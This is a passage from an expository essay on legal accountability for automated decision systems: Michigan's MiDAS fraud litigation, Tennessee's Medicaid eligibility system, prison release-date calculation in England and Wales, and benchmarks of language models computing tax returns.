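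The dissenting judge thought the harm occurred when the agency issued its finding, so a later appeal could not make up for the lack of fair warning. This seems closer to how people experienced MiDAS, since a right to appeal does little for someone who does not know they have been accused. But the majority also noted that nobody had linked these two supervisors to the undelivered mail or the unanswered phones. Under Section 1983, supervisors are liable only for their own conduct, so it becomes harder to hold any one official liable for the result as an agency divides the work on a system among more people.

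Geskey testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees, but he later drafted the letter in which the agency told the Department of Labor that federal regulations did not forbid automated decisions.

### Whether the suppliers only followed instructions

The district court dismissed the software company SAS from the case in 2020. According to BSP (2020), the law firm that defended SAS, the court held that neither SAS nor its software had any part in the injuries. The plaintiffs therefore had no standing to sue SAS, and the dismissal did not establish any general protection for suppliers.

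FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions were much more involved. FAST adapted its commercial software for the agency and configured almost all of MiDAS. CSG, a consulting firm, advised the agency on detecting fraud, helped write the request for bids and ran the office that managed the project.

The suppliers' main defense was that the agency had decided what MiDAS would do. The evidence supports much of this, particularly for FAST. An agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees, and it had been treating a failure to reply as fraud before it began working with FAST. CSG had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations, to say clearly on the form that the inquiry concerned fraud, and to warn people that they had to answer, but the agency did none of these.

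However, the agency's specification was partly CSG's work. CSG had recommended spreading earnings evenly across weeks if the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible figures. It urged the agency to change a culture in which employees were reluctant to find fraud, and it helped write the request for bids, which required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention." CSG's version of human review was also flawed because an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval.

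In 2021, Lawson allowed the claims against both firms to continue. He thought a jury could find that the faulty decisions were a foreseeable result of CSG's advice, even though the agency had the final say. He found FAST's argument more persuasive than CSG's because FAST may have had very little control over policy, but witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the forms. FAST had also promised in its contract that the templates would meet federal and state requirements for delivering notices.

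The firms also argued that, as private companies, they could not violate constitutional rights, which mostly bind governments. Lawson held in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) that the firms had worked so closely with the agency that Section 1983 applied to them. Their employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. A company that sells a finished program and has no role in running the project would probably be harder to sue on this basis.

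Private firms cannot claim qualified immunity in such cases, but they can argue that they relied in good faith on the law at the time. FAST made this argument, saying that nothing had prohibited automated decisions. Lawson disagreed because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims. He also rejected the agency's instructions as an excuse.

The suppliers were therefore at greater legal risk than the officials who had authority over them. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending when the Sixth Circuit granted the officials immunity in June 2023. Lawson's rulings did not find either firm liable, but they show that government suppliers can face trial over a system's design.

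### Tennessee's Medicaid system

In Tennessee, people harmed by an automated system won at trial without suing the company behind it. The system, introduced in March 2019, determined who was eligible for TennCare, the state's version of Medicaid, which is public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Deloitte and other contractors built it for more than $400 million, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid*. The system often failed to load the right data and assigned people to the wrong households.

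The class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, was against TennCare's director, Stephen Smith. Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that disadvantaged people "should not require luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to receive benefits the law entitles them to. He ruled that TennCare had violated the US Constitution's due process guarantee, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. According to the Network for Public Health Law, TennCare's failures included ending people's coverage without checking whether they qualified under another category, sending misleading notices or none at all, and denying people the chance to contest decisions.

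Software errors explain only part of this. Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the enrollees, points to hidden policies on reconsidering cases and unwritten appeal policies that contradicted the written rules. Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* reports that Crenshaw also found TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before fixing system-wide errors. The agency was responsible for leaving people without coverage after it knew about the problem, regardless of who wrote the faulty code.

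Crenshaw ordered the parties into mediation over the scope of an injunction, which would require TennCare to change its practices. Suing the deployer makes sense for that kind of remedy because the state controls eligibility and can order its contractor to make changes, and qualified immunity does not block an injunction. The enrollees did not have to prove which faults were Deloitte's, so the case does not settle whether the company is liable.

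Critics are therefore only partly right that such contracts leave nobody answerable for the design. Michigan paid compensation, and a court held Tennessee's program to account. But in both cases the state answered for how it had treated people. A judgment against one agency does not correct a design that others also use. WPLN's *Explained*, citing an investigation by Fortune and KFF Health News, reported that around 25 states had similar Deloitte systems with similar problems. People in each state may have to bring their own case.

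If suppliers were liable for everything, an agency could impose an unlawful rule and leave the programmer to pay for it. It seems fairer to hold suppliers responsible for what they recommended, designed or promised. On the Michigan evidence, CSG would be answerable for its advice on averaging and FAST for any defective notices it helped write, while the agency would remain responsible for treating silence as fraud. The Cahoo plaintiffs had to argue the suppliers' responsibility through a constitutional claim, whereas European product liability law starts with whether the product was defective.

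## Calculating prison release dates in England and Wales

In the Australia, Michigan and Tennessee failures, people lost money or health coverage. When a prison gets a release date wrong, it either holds someone unlawfully or releases someone who should still be in custody. In England and Wales, a judge sets the length of a sentence and prison staff work out the release date, partly by hand and partly with a rule-based program, the Calculate Release Dates service. The prison service's digital team developed the program, so the state is both developer and deployer.

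These calculations came under scrutiny after Chelmsford prison mistakenly released Hadush Kebatu, a sex offender awaiting deportation, in October 2025. The government asked Dame Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, to investigate his case and others like it. Her *Independent Review into Releases in Error* appeared in 2026.

### From a sentence to a date

On 23 September 2025, Chelmsford Magistrates' Court gave Kebatu prison terms of two, eight, four and eight months for four offences. The court ordered one eight-month term to run after the four-month term (consecutively) and the other two to run at the same time (concurrently). His total sentence was therefore 12 months, although the four terms add up to 22.

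The law then sets how much of the total a prisoner spends in custody. Since September 2024, many people on standard fixed-length sentences have left prison after serving 40%. Kebatu had to serve half because his offences were sexual. Twelve months from 23 September 2025 is 365 days, and half of that, rounded up, is 183.

Time in prison before the sentence, known as remand, counts toward those days. Kebatu had been on remand since 10 July, which gave him 75 days of credit and left 108 to serve. Counting 23 September as the first day, the 108th was 8 January 2026.

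The table gives release dates for the same sentence and remand credit under three different fractions. Prisons began using the one-third fraction only in October 2026, so the release date based on it is purely for comparison.

| Share served in custody | Days required | Days left after remand | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 183 | 108 | 8 January 2026 |
| 40% | 146 | 71 | 2 December 2025 |
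| One third | 122 | 47 | 8 November 2025 |

The earliest and latest dates are 61 days apart, and which date applies depends entirely on which rule covers the offence. The arithmetic is easy once someone has classified the case correctly, as with the American parent's filing status.

Real cases are often more complicated. Court staff deduct credit for time on a tagged curfew before they send the prison the warrant, which sets out the court's order. The prison may have to add days for misconduct. Courts also express sentences in days, weeks, months and years, and months vary in length, so four months is 120 days from 1 February 2026 but 123 days from 1 July. Owens recommends that the government explore standard lengths for months and years, or have judges announce the release date when they pass sentence. Announcing the date in court would let the defendant and the lawyers dispute it while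 everyone with the relevant information was still present.

### Why the prison released Kebatu

Kebatu's mistaken release on 24 October did not involve this calculation. A separate scheme allows the government to deport foreign prisoners after 30% of their sentence, a point he reached in late October. On the morning of the 24th, the prison should have handed him to a transport company to be taken to an immigration removal centre.

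Kebatu's file also contained a release licence, which sets the conditions for someone leaving prison to live in the community. Staff had prepared it in case the deportation fell through. The manager handling his discharge had no formal training in the task, focused on the licence and disregarded the deportation papers. The "Not For Release" box was ticked on a paper form, but the marker was missing from the digital record, and his gate pass was wrongly marked "Release." Kebatu went back to the gate and told staff that he should have been collected for deportation, but according to an internal investigation, they directed him to the train station.

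Police found him in London two days later, and the government deported him on 28 October. Better calculation software could not have prevented his mistaken release.

### What went wrong in other cases

The prison service recorded 262 releases in error in the year to March 2025. It recorded 179 the following year, a fall of 32%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error* (2026), the government's response to the review. Both totals are minimums, because prisons often discover a mistake only when the person comes back into custody. The more recent figure may therefore still rise.

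Owens examined 35 cases in detail. Fifteen involved a miscalculated sentence. Missed information, such as an unread email or an unprocessed warrant, played a part in 14 cases according to her review's summary table, or 16 according to its text. Seven cases involved a wrongly recorded court outcome and five a mistaken identity. Some cases fell into more than one group. She did not choose the cases to be representative, and her account of them relies on forms in which prisons explain their own mistakes, so the counts are only a rough guide to what usually goes wrong.

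In Case 13, a man had received a four-month sentence in May 2022 and a seven-year sentence in January 2023. Staff overlooked the first sentence, so they did not divide his remand time correctly between the two and gave him too much credit. A day in custody can count toward only one sentence, and a day spent serving one sentence does not count as remand time for another. The prison released him on 5 December 2024, 148 days early. He was at large for 174 days, during which he committed a serious firearms offence.

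In case 12, the mistake occurred before anyone needed to calculate a release date. A judge sentenced a man to 20 weeks in prison, but the court clerk recorded a non-custodial sentence and the man walked out of court. An email that could have exposed the mistake went to the wrong prison, which neither acted on it nor forwarded it. The man was unlawfully free for 255 days and committed another assault. Owens thinks the error would probably have remained undetected if the man had not reoffended.

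Staff in each prison's offender management unit calculate the dates, often under poor conditions. At Hull prison, the inbox for court messages received more than 60 emails in two hours. In November 2025, about 70% of the case administrators in these units had completed sentence calculation training, which the prison service considers essential.

### People held too long

Because the official figures include only errors that someone has noticed, Owens urged the ministry to look for others. Specialists recalculated the dates for 386 randomly chosen releases from early 2024 and early 2025. They found that prisons had released two people a few days early without anyone realizing, and had held 14 too long, half of them for one day and one for 12 days.

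The ministry concluded that fewer than 1% of releases were probably in error. Owens disagreed that the sample could establish this, and she was right. Two cases in 386 are compatible with a true rate of undetected errors from under 0.1% to almost 1.9%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. The original random sample had also included four errors that the ministry already knew about and replaced with other cases. The Office for National Statistics thought that so many known errors were very unlikely to turn up by chance.

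The 14 late releases are stronger evidence of a problem, since they make up 3.6% of the sample. They received far less attention than the early releases, and the prison service does not publish figures on unlawful detention. This is politically understandable, because a prisoner who leaves a day late does not alarm the public. But checking only for early releases could encourage staff to err towards releasing prisoners late, and Owens recommends collecting data on both.

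### The Calculate Release Dates service

In 2022, staff still checked every release date by hand. *Calculate Release Dates* (Rhodes and Docherty, 2022) describes them working from paper court orders with a calculator and comparing the result with NOMIS, the national prisoner database. NOMIS was slow to incorporate new legislation and sometimes produced wrong dates. When its date differed from theirs, staff started to doubt themselves. Emily Docherty, who signed off calculations at Holme House prison, wrote that moving to a system without a manual check "feels like something out of reach."

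The new program reached all prisons by July 2024. It takes the sentence details that staff have entered in NOMIS and applies the release rules to them. It can produce dates for 98.5% of prisoners on fixed-length sentences, according to an annex to Owens's review. (The Ministry of Justice's response gives the same percentage for "sentence types," which is a different measure, since a few rare types may cover very few people.)

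Officials told Owens that the service had removed 45% of the manual paper calculations. They put its accuracy at 99.996%, based on reported bugs. If that figure refers to individual calculations, about one in 25,000 is wrong.

That figure measures how reliably the program applies its rules, based only on the faults users have noticed. It does not cover wrong inputs. If a clerk had entered 100 days of remand for Kebatu instead of 75, the program would have correctly subtracted 100 and returned 14 December, 25 days too early. Nobody would have reported a bug, because the software would have worked as intended.

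In the review of 386 releases, specialists were able to take 42 cases that staff had not previously run through the service, run them afterward, and compare the results with their own. The dates matched in 38. In the other four, the program gave a wrong date because of data entry errors in NOMIS. That is an error rate of almost 10%, compared with the 0.004% suggested by the bug reports. The sample is small and may not be typical, and the wrong dates did not necessarily lead to wrong releases. Still, it seems clear that most of the risk comes from the data rather than the program's arithmetic.

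This is also the reason for keeping paper calculations alongside the service. They mainly confirm that someone copied the warrant correctly into NOMIS, which they can do only if the checker takes the figures from the warrant and not from the screen. To guard against automation bias, the checker should also calculate the date before seeing the program's result. The ministry's specialists used a "blind check" of this kind when they reviewed the sample.

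Owens called the service a step in the right direction but had seen no persuasive evidence that it was reducing errors. The annual totals cannot show whether it was. Recorded errors rose to 262 in the year the program reached every prison, but the government also changed release policy 20 times between March 2023 and November 2025. The later fall coincided with new checks in courts and prisons. Comparing the prisons that received the program first with those still waiting for it would have been more informative, if someone had also audited releases at both.

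The ministry is spending up to £4 million to expand the service, and within two years it wants court data to flow directly into the correct prison record. This would eliminate many copying errors, but it would not have helped in case 12, where the clerk recorded the wrong outcome. It would also remove a point at which prison staff read the warrant and might question it. Checking the court's record therefore becomes more important as the later steps become automatic. In March 2026, the government introduced fairly simple hourly checks in the Crown Court, which handles serious cases, to flag every change in a defendant's custody status. The Ministry of Justice credits them with preventing ten releases in error in their first month, which is a lot when the annual total is 179.

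### When the rules are wrong

A calculation based on perfect data can still fail if the rules have a gap. In September 2024, the government reduced the time that many prisoners had to serve from half to 40% of their sentence. It excluded several offences, including breach of a restraining order, but the exclusion did not cover prisoners held for that offence under an older law that Parliament had since repealed. Prisons released 38 of these prisoners early, including one whom the government missed in its first count.

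Anyone who applied the list of exclusions literally, by hand or with software, would probably have made the same mistake. Testing the new rule on current prisoners' records might have exposed it, because the outdated offence would have appeared in the data. Officials told Owens that an amendment had closed the gap and that all 38 had returned to custody, but she received no evidence of this.

These 38 releases also make the later improvement look larger than it was. Without them, the total for the year to March 2025 would have been 224, and the fall to 179 would have been about 20% instead of 32%.

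A coding error in the US state of Washington lasted much longer. In 2002, the state's supreme court ruled that prisons had to honor the credit for good behavior that people had earned in county jails. The Department of Corrections changed its software to comply, but the new code gave too much credit to prisoners whose sentences included extra time for circumstances such as using a weapon. State law did not allow good behavior to shorten that extra time. The state initially estimated that as many as 3,200 people left prison early over 13 years, by a median of 49 days.

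The department learned of the fault in December 2012, when a victim's family calculated an offender's release date and found that the official one was too early. A state lawyer advised the department that it did not need to recalculate every date by hand while it waited for a software fix. Staff then repeatedly postponed the fix. Governor Jay Inslee made the problem public in December 2015, by which time prisoners who should still have been in custody had killed at least two people.

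A measure of accuracy based on reported bugs would have missed the fault until that family complained. This is the best argument for keeping some manual calculations in England even if the data problems go away. Specialists wouldn't have to check every prisoner's dates, since they could probably find a similar coding error by calculating dates directly from the law for a modest sample of each kind of sentence. Washington's three-year delay is harder to excuse than the original bug, because the department could have recalculated the dates of people approaching release by hand while it waited for the programmers.

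### AI tools around the calculation

The Ministry of Justice has also been developing AI tools for the offender management units. These tools find information or explain policy, but the rule-based program or a member of staff still works out the release date.

One tool, the "smart inbox," sorts court warrants and sends them to the right prison. In its first full week of testing at Wandsworth prison, it found 15 misdirected warrants a day. By April 2026, every prison that takes people directly from court, known as a reception prison, was using it. *Prisons and probation*, a page of the UK government's plan for digital services, says that the new tools also automatically extract key information from warrant emails.

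Another tool looks for aliases, duplicate records and misspelled names. In one of Owens's cases, a prison released a man 20 days early because a further imprisonment order spelled his surname differently and a routine check missed it. A tool that suggested possible matches could have helped, but someone would still need to confirm that the records belonged to the same man, because combining two people's records could lead a prison to hold one of them for the other's sentence.

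The ministry has also built a chatbot that answers staff questions about sentencing policy. When Owens reported, sentence calculation experts had evaluated it and developers were improving its accuracy before a wider launch. This tool probably needs the closest supervision of the three, because a confidently worded but wrong answer about which release rule applies could lead an administrator to miscalculate a whole series of dates, whereas a missing warrant may eventually be found. Showing the relevant passage of the official policy beside each answer would at least make checking easier. Owens thought the ministry should concentrate on simplifying the rules before giving staff more advice about them.

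She regarded all these tools as "sticking plasters" until the courts and prisons have connected systems. That may slightly understate the value of the smart inbox. Fifteen misdirected warrants a day at one prison is a serious problem, and the ministry could deploy the tool within months, while replacing the underlying systems will take years.

### The October 2026 releases

On 1 October 2026, prisons began releasing people under the Sentencing Act 2026, which Parliament passed in January to relieve overcrowding. Eligible prisoners now leave after a third of their sentence instead of 40% or 50%. About 700 people left on the first day, and the government expects to release about 4,500 early by June 2027, according to Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026). A second group of about 650 followed in mid-October, according to Eastern Eye's *Why 650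 More Prisoners Are Being Released Early in the UK* (2026).

The releases will take place in ten stages, the last on 8 June 2027, according to the Howard League, a prison reform charity. The stages depend on sentence length, and the first covers sentences under 575 days. So for now, staff have to apply different fractions to people who committed similar offences, and recalculate as each new group becomes eligible.

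Late changes made this harder. The Prison Reform Trust's *The Sentencing Act 2026* explains that the government had planned to start on 2 September, but postponed the first stage by a month while it reviewed the scheme. On 30 August the government added further exclusions for "unlawful killing," which includes manslaughter and causing death by dangerous driving. Pia Sinha, the trust's chief executive, said the exemptions had "disrupted the careful planning" that the scheme required (Hewson 2026, *PRT comment*).

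Owens blamed earlier mistakes on much the same conditions: new rules, a revised list of excluded offences and little time to prepare. Releasing people in stages should help, since officials can correct a fault found in one group before they release the next. But they will find faults in time only if they audit the releases soon afterward, rather than waiting for people to return to custody.

### Who answers for a wrong date

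English law is strict when a prison holds someone too long. The leading case is *R v Governor of Brockhill Prison, ex parte Evans (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 2000.

Michelle Evans received several concurrent sentences in 1996, the longest of them two years, and had spent time on remand for different offences. The governor calculated her release date according to earlier court rulings, under which remand for one offence reduced only the sentence for that offence. Under the old approach, if a prisoner had a two-year sentence with 30 days of remand and a shorter concurrent sentence with 60 different days of remand, only the 30 days would bring forward the release date.

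Evans challenged this, and a court decided that the earlier rulings were wrong and that prisons had to treat the concurrent terms as a single sentence and deduct all the relevant time on remand. By then she had spent 59 days too many in prison. She sued for false imprisonment, and the House of Lords upheld an award of £5,000.

The governor's defense was that he had followed the law as the courts had explained it and would have been defying them if he had released Evans sooner. The judges accepted that he was not at fault but held that false imprisonment does not require fault. Evans had been held for 59 days without lawful authority, and the governor's good faith did not make her detention lawful. Her sentence did not authorize the extra days either, because the court had ordered two years and left the prison to work out what that meant in days.

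This seems the right result, although it is hard on the governor personally. Somebody had to bear the loss caused by the mistaken rulings, and it was fairer for the state to bear it than for the woman it had wrongly detained. The award did not require anyone to find that the governor had behaved badly.

A governor who relied on court judgments was liable, so the same should be true of one who relied on the Calculate Release Dates service, however accurate the program usually is. A prisoner would not need to prove that the code was defective or find out who had entered the wrong number. Such a claim would be far simpler than the Michigan litigation, where the people accused of fraud had to work out what the agency and its contractors had each done.

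The rule in *Evans* protects the person in custody, so someone harmed by a prisoner released too early would need another legal basis for a claim, such as negligence, which does require fault.

In the prison service, responsibility often falls on junior staff. Rhodes and Docherty report that staff who check a calculation feel personally responsible if it leads to a mistaken release. After Kebatu's release, the prison service began disciplinary proceedings against two employees. It has since introduced checklists that require governors to confirm each step. Owens found that these were probably giving false reassurance, because neither governors nor the managers who discharge prisoners are experts in sentence calculation. A governor who signs a checklist can be held responsible for a wrong date, but is unlikely to catch the error without being able to recalculate the date.

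The 14 people in the ministry's sample whom prisons had held too long could probably claim compensation under *Evans*, but they would first have to learn that their release dates were wrong.

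## Tax returns computed by software and language models

Like the Calculate Release Dates service, the commercial software that many Americans use for their tax returns is rule-based. Companies have built only about a dozen of these programs, according to *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025). Direct File, a free filing program that the IRS used to offer, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026). Researchers are now testing whether language models can calculate each person's tax directly or write the code that calculates it.

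### One rule in two designs

The federal limit on deducting state and local taxes is a rule short enough to illustrate both designs. For 2025, a taxpayer who itemizes can deduct up to $40,000 of these taxes from her income. The limit falls by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. The $40,000, $500,000 and $10,000 amounts are halved for a married person who files separately.

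Suppose a single woman had an income of $560,000 and paid $45,000 in state and local taxes. Her income is $60,000 over the threshold, which lowers the limit by $18,000, so she can deduct $22,000.

In the direct design, a language model receives her records, perhaps with the text of the rule, and produces the deduction. A person can check the input figures and recalculate the answer. The model may also write out its reasoning, but *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) warns that such reasoning can badly mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. If the model applies the flat $10,000 limit from before Congress changed the law in July 2025, her deduction will be $12,000 too low. Correcting her return does not change the model, which may or may not make the same mistake on the next taxpayer's return.

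In the other design, the model translates the rule into code, and an ordinary program, called a solver, runs it. The version by Han and colleagues is a few lines in the programming language Lean. It starts with $40,000, subtracts 30% of the excess income, raises the result to $10,000 if it is lower, and returns the smaller of that limit and the taxes paid. A tax lawyer can compare those lines with the rule once for all taxpayers and test them on invented cases, after which only the facts need checking for each person.

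The rule uses *modified* adjusted gross income, which adds back certain foreign earnings that the taxpayer has excluded. The code uses plain adjusted gross income, and a comment beside it describes the two as roughly the same. They are the same for most people, but someone with $500,000 of adjusted gross income and $100,000 of excluded foreign wages should have a limit of $10,000, and the code would allow $40,000. A specialist could find and fix this error in minutes.

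### A hundred invented tax cases

Jurayj and colleagues compared the designs on SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, which consists of nine sections of the federal tax code and 376 invented cases with known answers. They used the 100 cases that ask how much tax somebody owes, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the known answer to the nearest dollar.

In the direct method, the model calculated the tax after reading all nine sections and the facts of the case. In a second method, it wrote both the rules and the facts in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a solver ran the result. If the program crashed, ran for more than ten seconds or gave its output in the wrong form, the system gave no answer. In a third method, people had already written the statutes in Prolog, so the model only had to translate the facts, with five similar solved cases as examples.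 Some tests also accepted an answer only when two separate attempts agreed.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, writes rules and facts as code | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, writes rules and facts as code | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, translates the facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
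| GPT-4.1, translates the facts only, and a direct answer must agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |
| Decline every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |

These are all OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the differences between methods are still informative. Writing code helped o3 a great deal. It helped GPT-5 mainly by turning some wrong answers into refusals. Of the cases it answered, GPT-5 got 24% wrong when answering directly and 20% wrong when writing code. The larger improvement came when people had formalized the statutes first.

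The break-even price is the least a company could charge per return if it paid for all of its system's mistakes. If the system overstates the tax, the company pays the whole excess. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct amount, whichever is greater, the company pays 20% of the shortfall, which is the usual federal penalty. Smaller understatements cost nothing. If the system refuses to answer, the company pays $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing. For example, if the correct tax is $20,000, an answer of $24,000 costs the company $4,000, an answer of $14,000 costs $1,200, and an answer of $16,000 costs nothing.

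Refusals made up most of GPT-5's lowest price of $15.78 per case. It refused five of 100 cases, which added $13.50 per case, while its nine wrong returns added only $2.28 per case, or $228 in total. None of the nine can have understated the tax by enough to incur a penalty, because one such error would have cost more than $1,000. Requiring two matching attempts reduced the wrong returns to six but doubled the refusals, raising the price to $29.28. The GPT-4.1 combination that made no mistakes was about nine times as expensive as the cheapest system because it refused more than half the cases.

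Pricing errors this way is better than counting them, since a taxpayer cares much more about a $10,000 mistake than a $3 one. But the formula underestimates the cost of understating tax. Someone whose return is $4,000 short still owes the $4,000, with interest, and has to deal with the IRS if it notices. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the IRS catches every large understatement, which it does not. The estimates are also rough, because a few enormous errors can dominate a sample of 100. GPT-5's direct answers cost an estimated $299 per case, plus or minus about $288.

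### When the statute has two readings

SARA's creators edited its nine sections to make them unambiguous, so each case has one right answer. Real statutes are more ambiguous. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) discusses a man who has owned and lived in his house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and a year later he sells the house because her job has moved. Couples can exclude up to $500,000 of the gain on a home from tax if both have lived there long enough, normally two years, but the wife has lived there for only one.

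The law gives partial relief to people who have to move early, but its wording supports two results. The couple might exclude the full $500,000, or they might exclude $375,000, which is $250,000 for him and half of that for her. IRS regulations have since settled on the lower figure. Before that, anyone formalizing the statute had to choose a reading, and the finished program would have returned the same number every time without showing that a choice had been made.

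A language model may also miss the conflict. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, detected it with only one of three prompting methods. The researchers then encoded both readings and had the program flag cases where the results differed. This check is an advantage of formalization, but it works only if someone suspects that there are two readings.

### Language models on whole returns

A complete return links dozens of such rules, and an error in one line carries into the lines that depend on it. Bock and colleagues at the software company Column Tax tested models on 51 invented federal returns for 2024. Each model received every fact it needed, sorted into labeled fields. In July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 32% of the returns without an error and got 81% of individual lines right.

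Some of the errors were tiny. The IRS tells people with taxable income under $100,000 to look up their tax in a table, where everyone within a $50 band of income owes the same amount. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, the table gives $2,792. Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets instead and got $2,789. (The divorced parent's $3,948 bill also came from the brackets. If the IRS builds its 2026 table the same way, her return should show $3,951.) Allowing a $5 difference on each line raised Gemini's score to 52%, so almost half of its returns contained a larger error.

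Models have improved since. Han and colleagues tested newer models on returns for 2025, and GPT-6 completed 38% correctly without help and 66% with web search. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 40% correctly without help and 64% with search. Search probably helped so much because Congress changed many of the rules during 2025.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, comes closer to what a human preparer does because it withholds some of the facts, and the model has to ask a simulated taxpayer for them. The taxpayer answers only the exact question asked, so a model that never asks about medical bills will not hear about them. An accountant reviewed all 55 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at completing every checked field correctly, doing so in 64.0% of filings. Claude Fable 5.1 was best at getting the final outcome right, which it did 81.8% of the time, though a return can show the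 right refund and still contain a wrong entry.

Benchmark results conflict on whether arithmetic is the models' weak point. micro1's *Realm* tested models from early 2026 on full returns and found that they passed about 50% of the checks on copying figures from documents, but only 23% of the checks on final values such as the refund. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which asks separate questions about corporate tax, found that calculation was the easiest category for nearly every model. The top score there was 88%, while no model scored above 74% on preparing forms and filings. Both results make sense if single calculations are fairly easy and long chains of them are hard. For example, if a model has a 99% chance of getting each line right and its errors are independent, it will complete a 40-line return without an error only about two-thirds of the time.

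### Code checked against human-written returns

*Law and Order* avoids the chain of separate guesses by having the model write the program once. Han and colleagues started from IRS and state tax forms and their instructions, which are more concrete than the statutes. They represented each box on a form as a small function, and the model wrote code for the boxes that require a calculation. They then ran the program on returns that already had a human-written answer for every box. When a box was wrong, the model rewrote its function and the program ran again, for up to 20 rounds. The researchers then froze the code and tested it on the separate returns from TaxCalcBench.

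With GPT-6, the finished program got all of those returns right, compared with 66% when the same model calculated them directly with web search. GPT-6's first draft of the program already scored 95%, so most of the improvement came from writing code rather than from repairing it. A simpler repair method, in which the model revises the whole program after seeing what failed, also reached 100% on the 2025 returns but only 86% on the 2024 returns.

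Other models benefited less consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85% with box-by-box repair and 95% with the simpler method. GPT-5.5 scored 95% for 2025 but only 35% for 2024, mainly because its code miscalculated the refund line, which made every return with a refund incorrect.

The paper describes 51 test returns, but some of its percentages for 2025 are impossible with that number. A score of 66% is possible with 50 returns, and scores of 95% and 85% are possible with 40, so the models may not all have been tested on the same returns. The 2024 scores are consistent with 51 returns, and GPT-6's program got all of those right too.

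This kind of verification requires someone to have the right answers already. The returns used for repairs came from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program with more than 16,000 lines of human-written code, so the method depended on the same kind of software it is meant to produce. For a new tax, experts would have to work out the answers by hand. They might not need many, since the repair set for 2024 had at most two returns per form.

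The researchers compared Claude Opus 5.5's code for 50 boxes with the reference code. They proved 43 pairs equivalent and found differences in the other seven. Six were the model's mistakes. In one, it left a colon out of the label for a spouse's date of birth, so the program for Virginia's form never counted a spouse as over 65. The seventh mistake was in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000, so a model told to match the reference would have changed correct code to include the same error.

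The returns used for repairs reached about 94% of the boxes but only 44% of the program's branches, the alternative paths that the code can take depending on the facts. The test returns reached 73% of the branches. The limit on state and local taxes, for example, has a separate branch for married people who file separately, and a wrong figure there would go undetected unless one of the returns belonged to such a person. The 51 returns are not a random sample of real ones, and even if they were, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

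None of this checks the facts, such as whether the divorced parent chose the right filing status.

### Penalties and the reasonable-cause defense

Americans calculate their own tax and sign the return, whereas in some countries the tax authority's computers issue the assessment. If a return understates the tax, the taxpayer owes the difference with interest, whatever caused the mistake.

The IRS can add an accuracy-related penalty of 20% of an underpayment that resulted from negligence or was "substantial." For an individual, substantial generally means an understatement of more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. In one U.S. Tax Court case, the IRS had disallowed a taxpayer's business deductions, calculated that she owed another $7,896 for one year, and added a penalty of $1,579. If the divorced parent wrongly claimed to be a head of household, her $1,072 underpayment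 would be too small to count as substantial, so the IRS would have to show negligence to add a penalty, which would be about $214.

A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. According to the law firm Gray Reed, the regulations mention an honest misunderstanding of fact or law and an isolated error in computing or copying a figure. Relying on a professional adviser can also qualify. Courts generally ask whether the adviser was competent, whether the taxpayer supplied accurate information, and whether she followed the advice in good faith.

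This defense sometimes works even when the advice was wrong. Federal Tax Procedure (2026) reports that the Tax Court excused a couple named George from contested penalties over research tax credits because they had reasonably relied on alliantgroup, a large advisory firm. However, Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* describes *Ataya v. Commissioner*, in which the court upheld penalties in 2025 against taxpayers who had used a preparer but could not show sufficient reliance on professional advice.

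### Taxpayers who blamed their software

Relying on software has usually been a much weaker excuse for errors on a tax return than relying on an adviser. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court observed that tax software is only as good as the information people put into it. In *Dasent v. Commissioner* (2018), it held that software does not count as professional advice.

Courts rarely excuse errors made with tax software, and when they do, the errors are small and honest. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court excused a man who had incorrectly entered figures from an unfamiliar form into his tax program, because the error was isolated and he had otherwise been careful. The court used a simplified procedure, so the decision is not a precedent. In a footnote in *Morales v. Commissioner* (2012), the court suggested that relying on software might also be reasonable if the taxpayer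 had evidence of an error in its programming or instructions.

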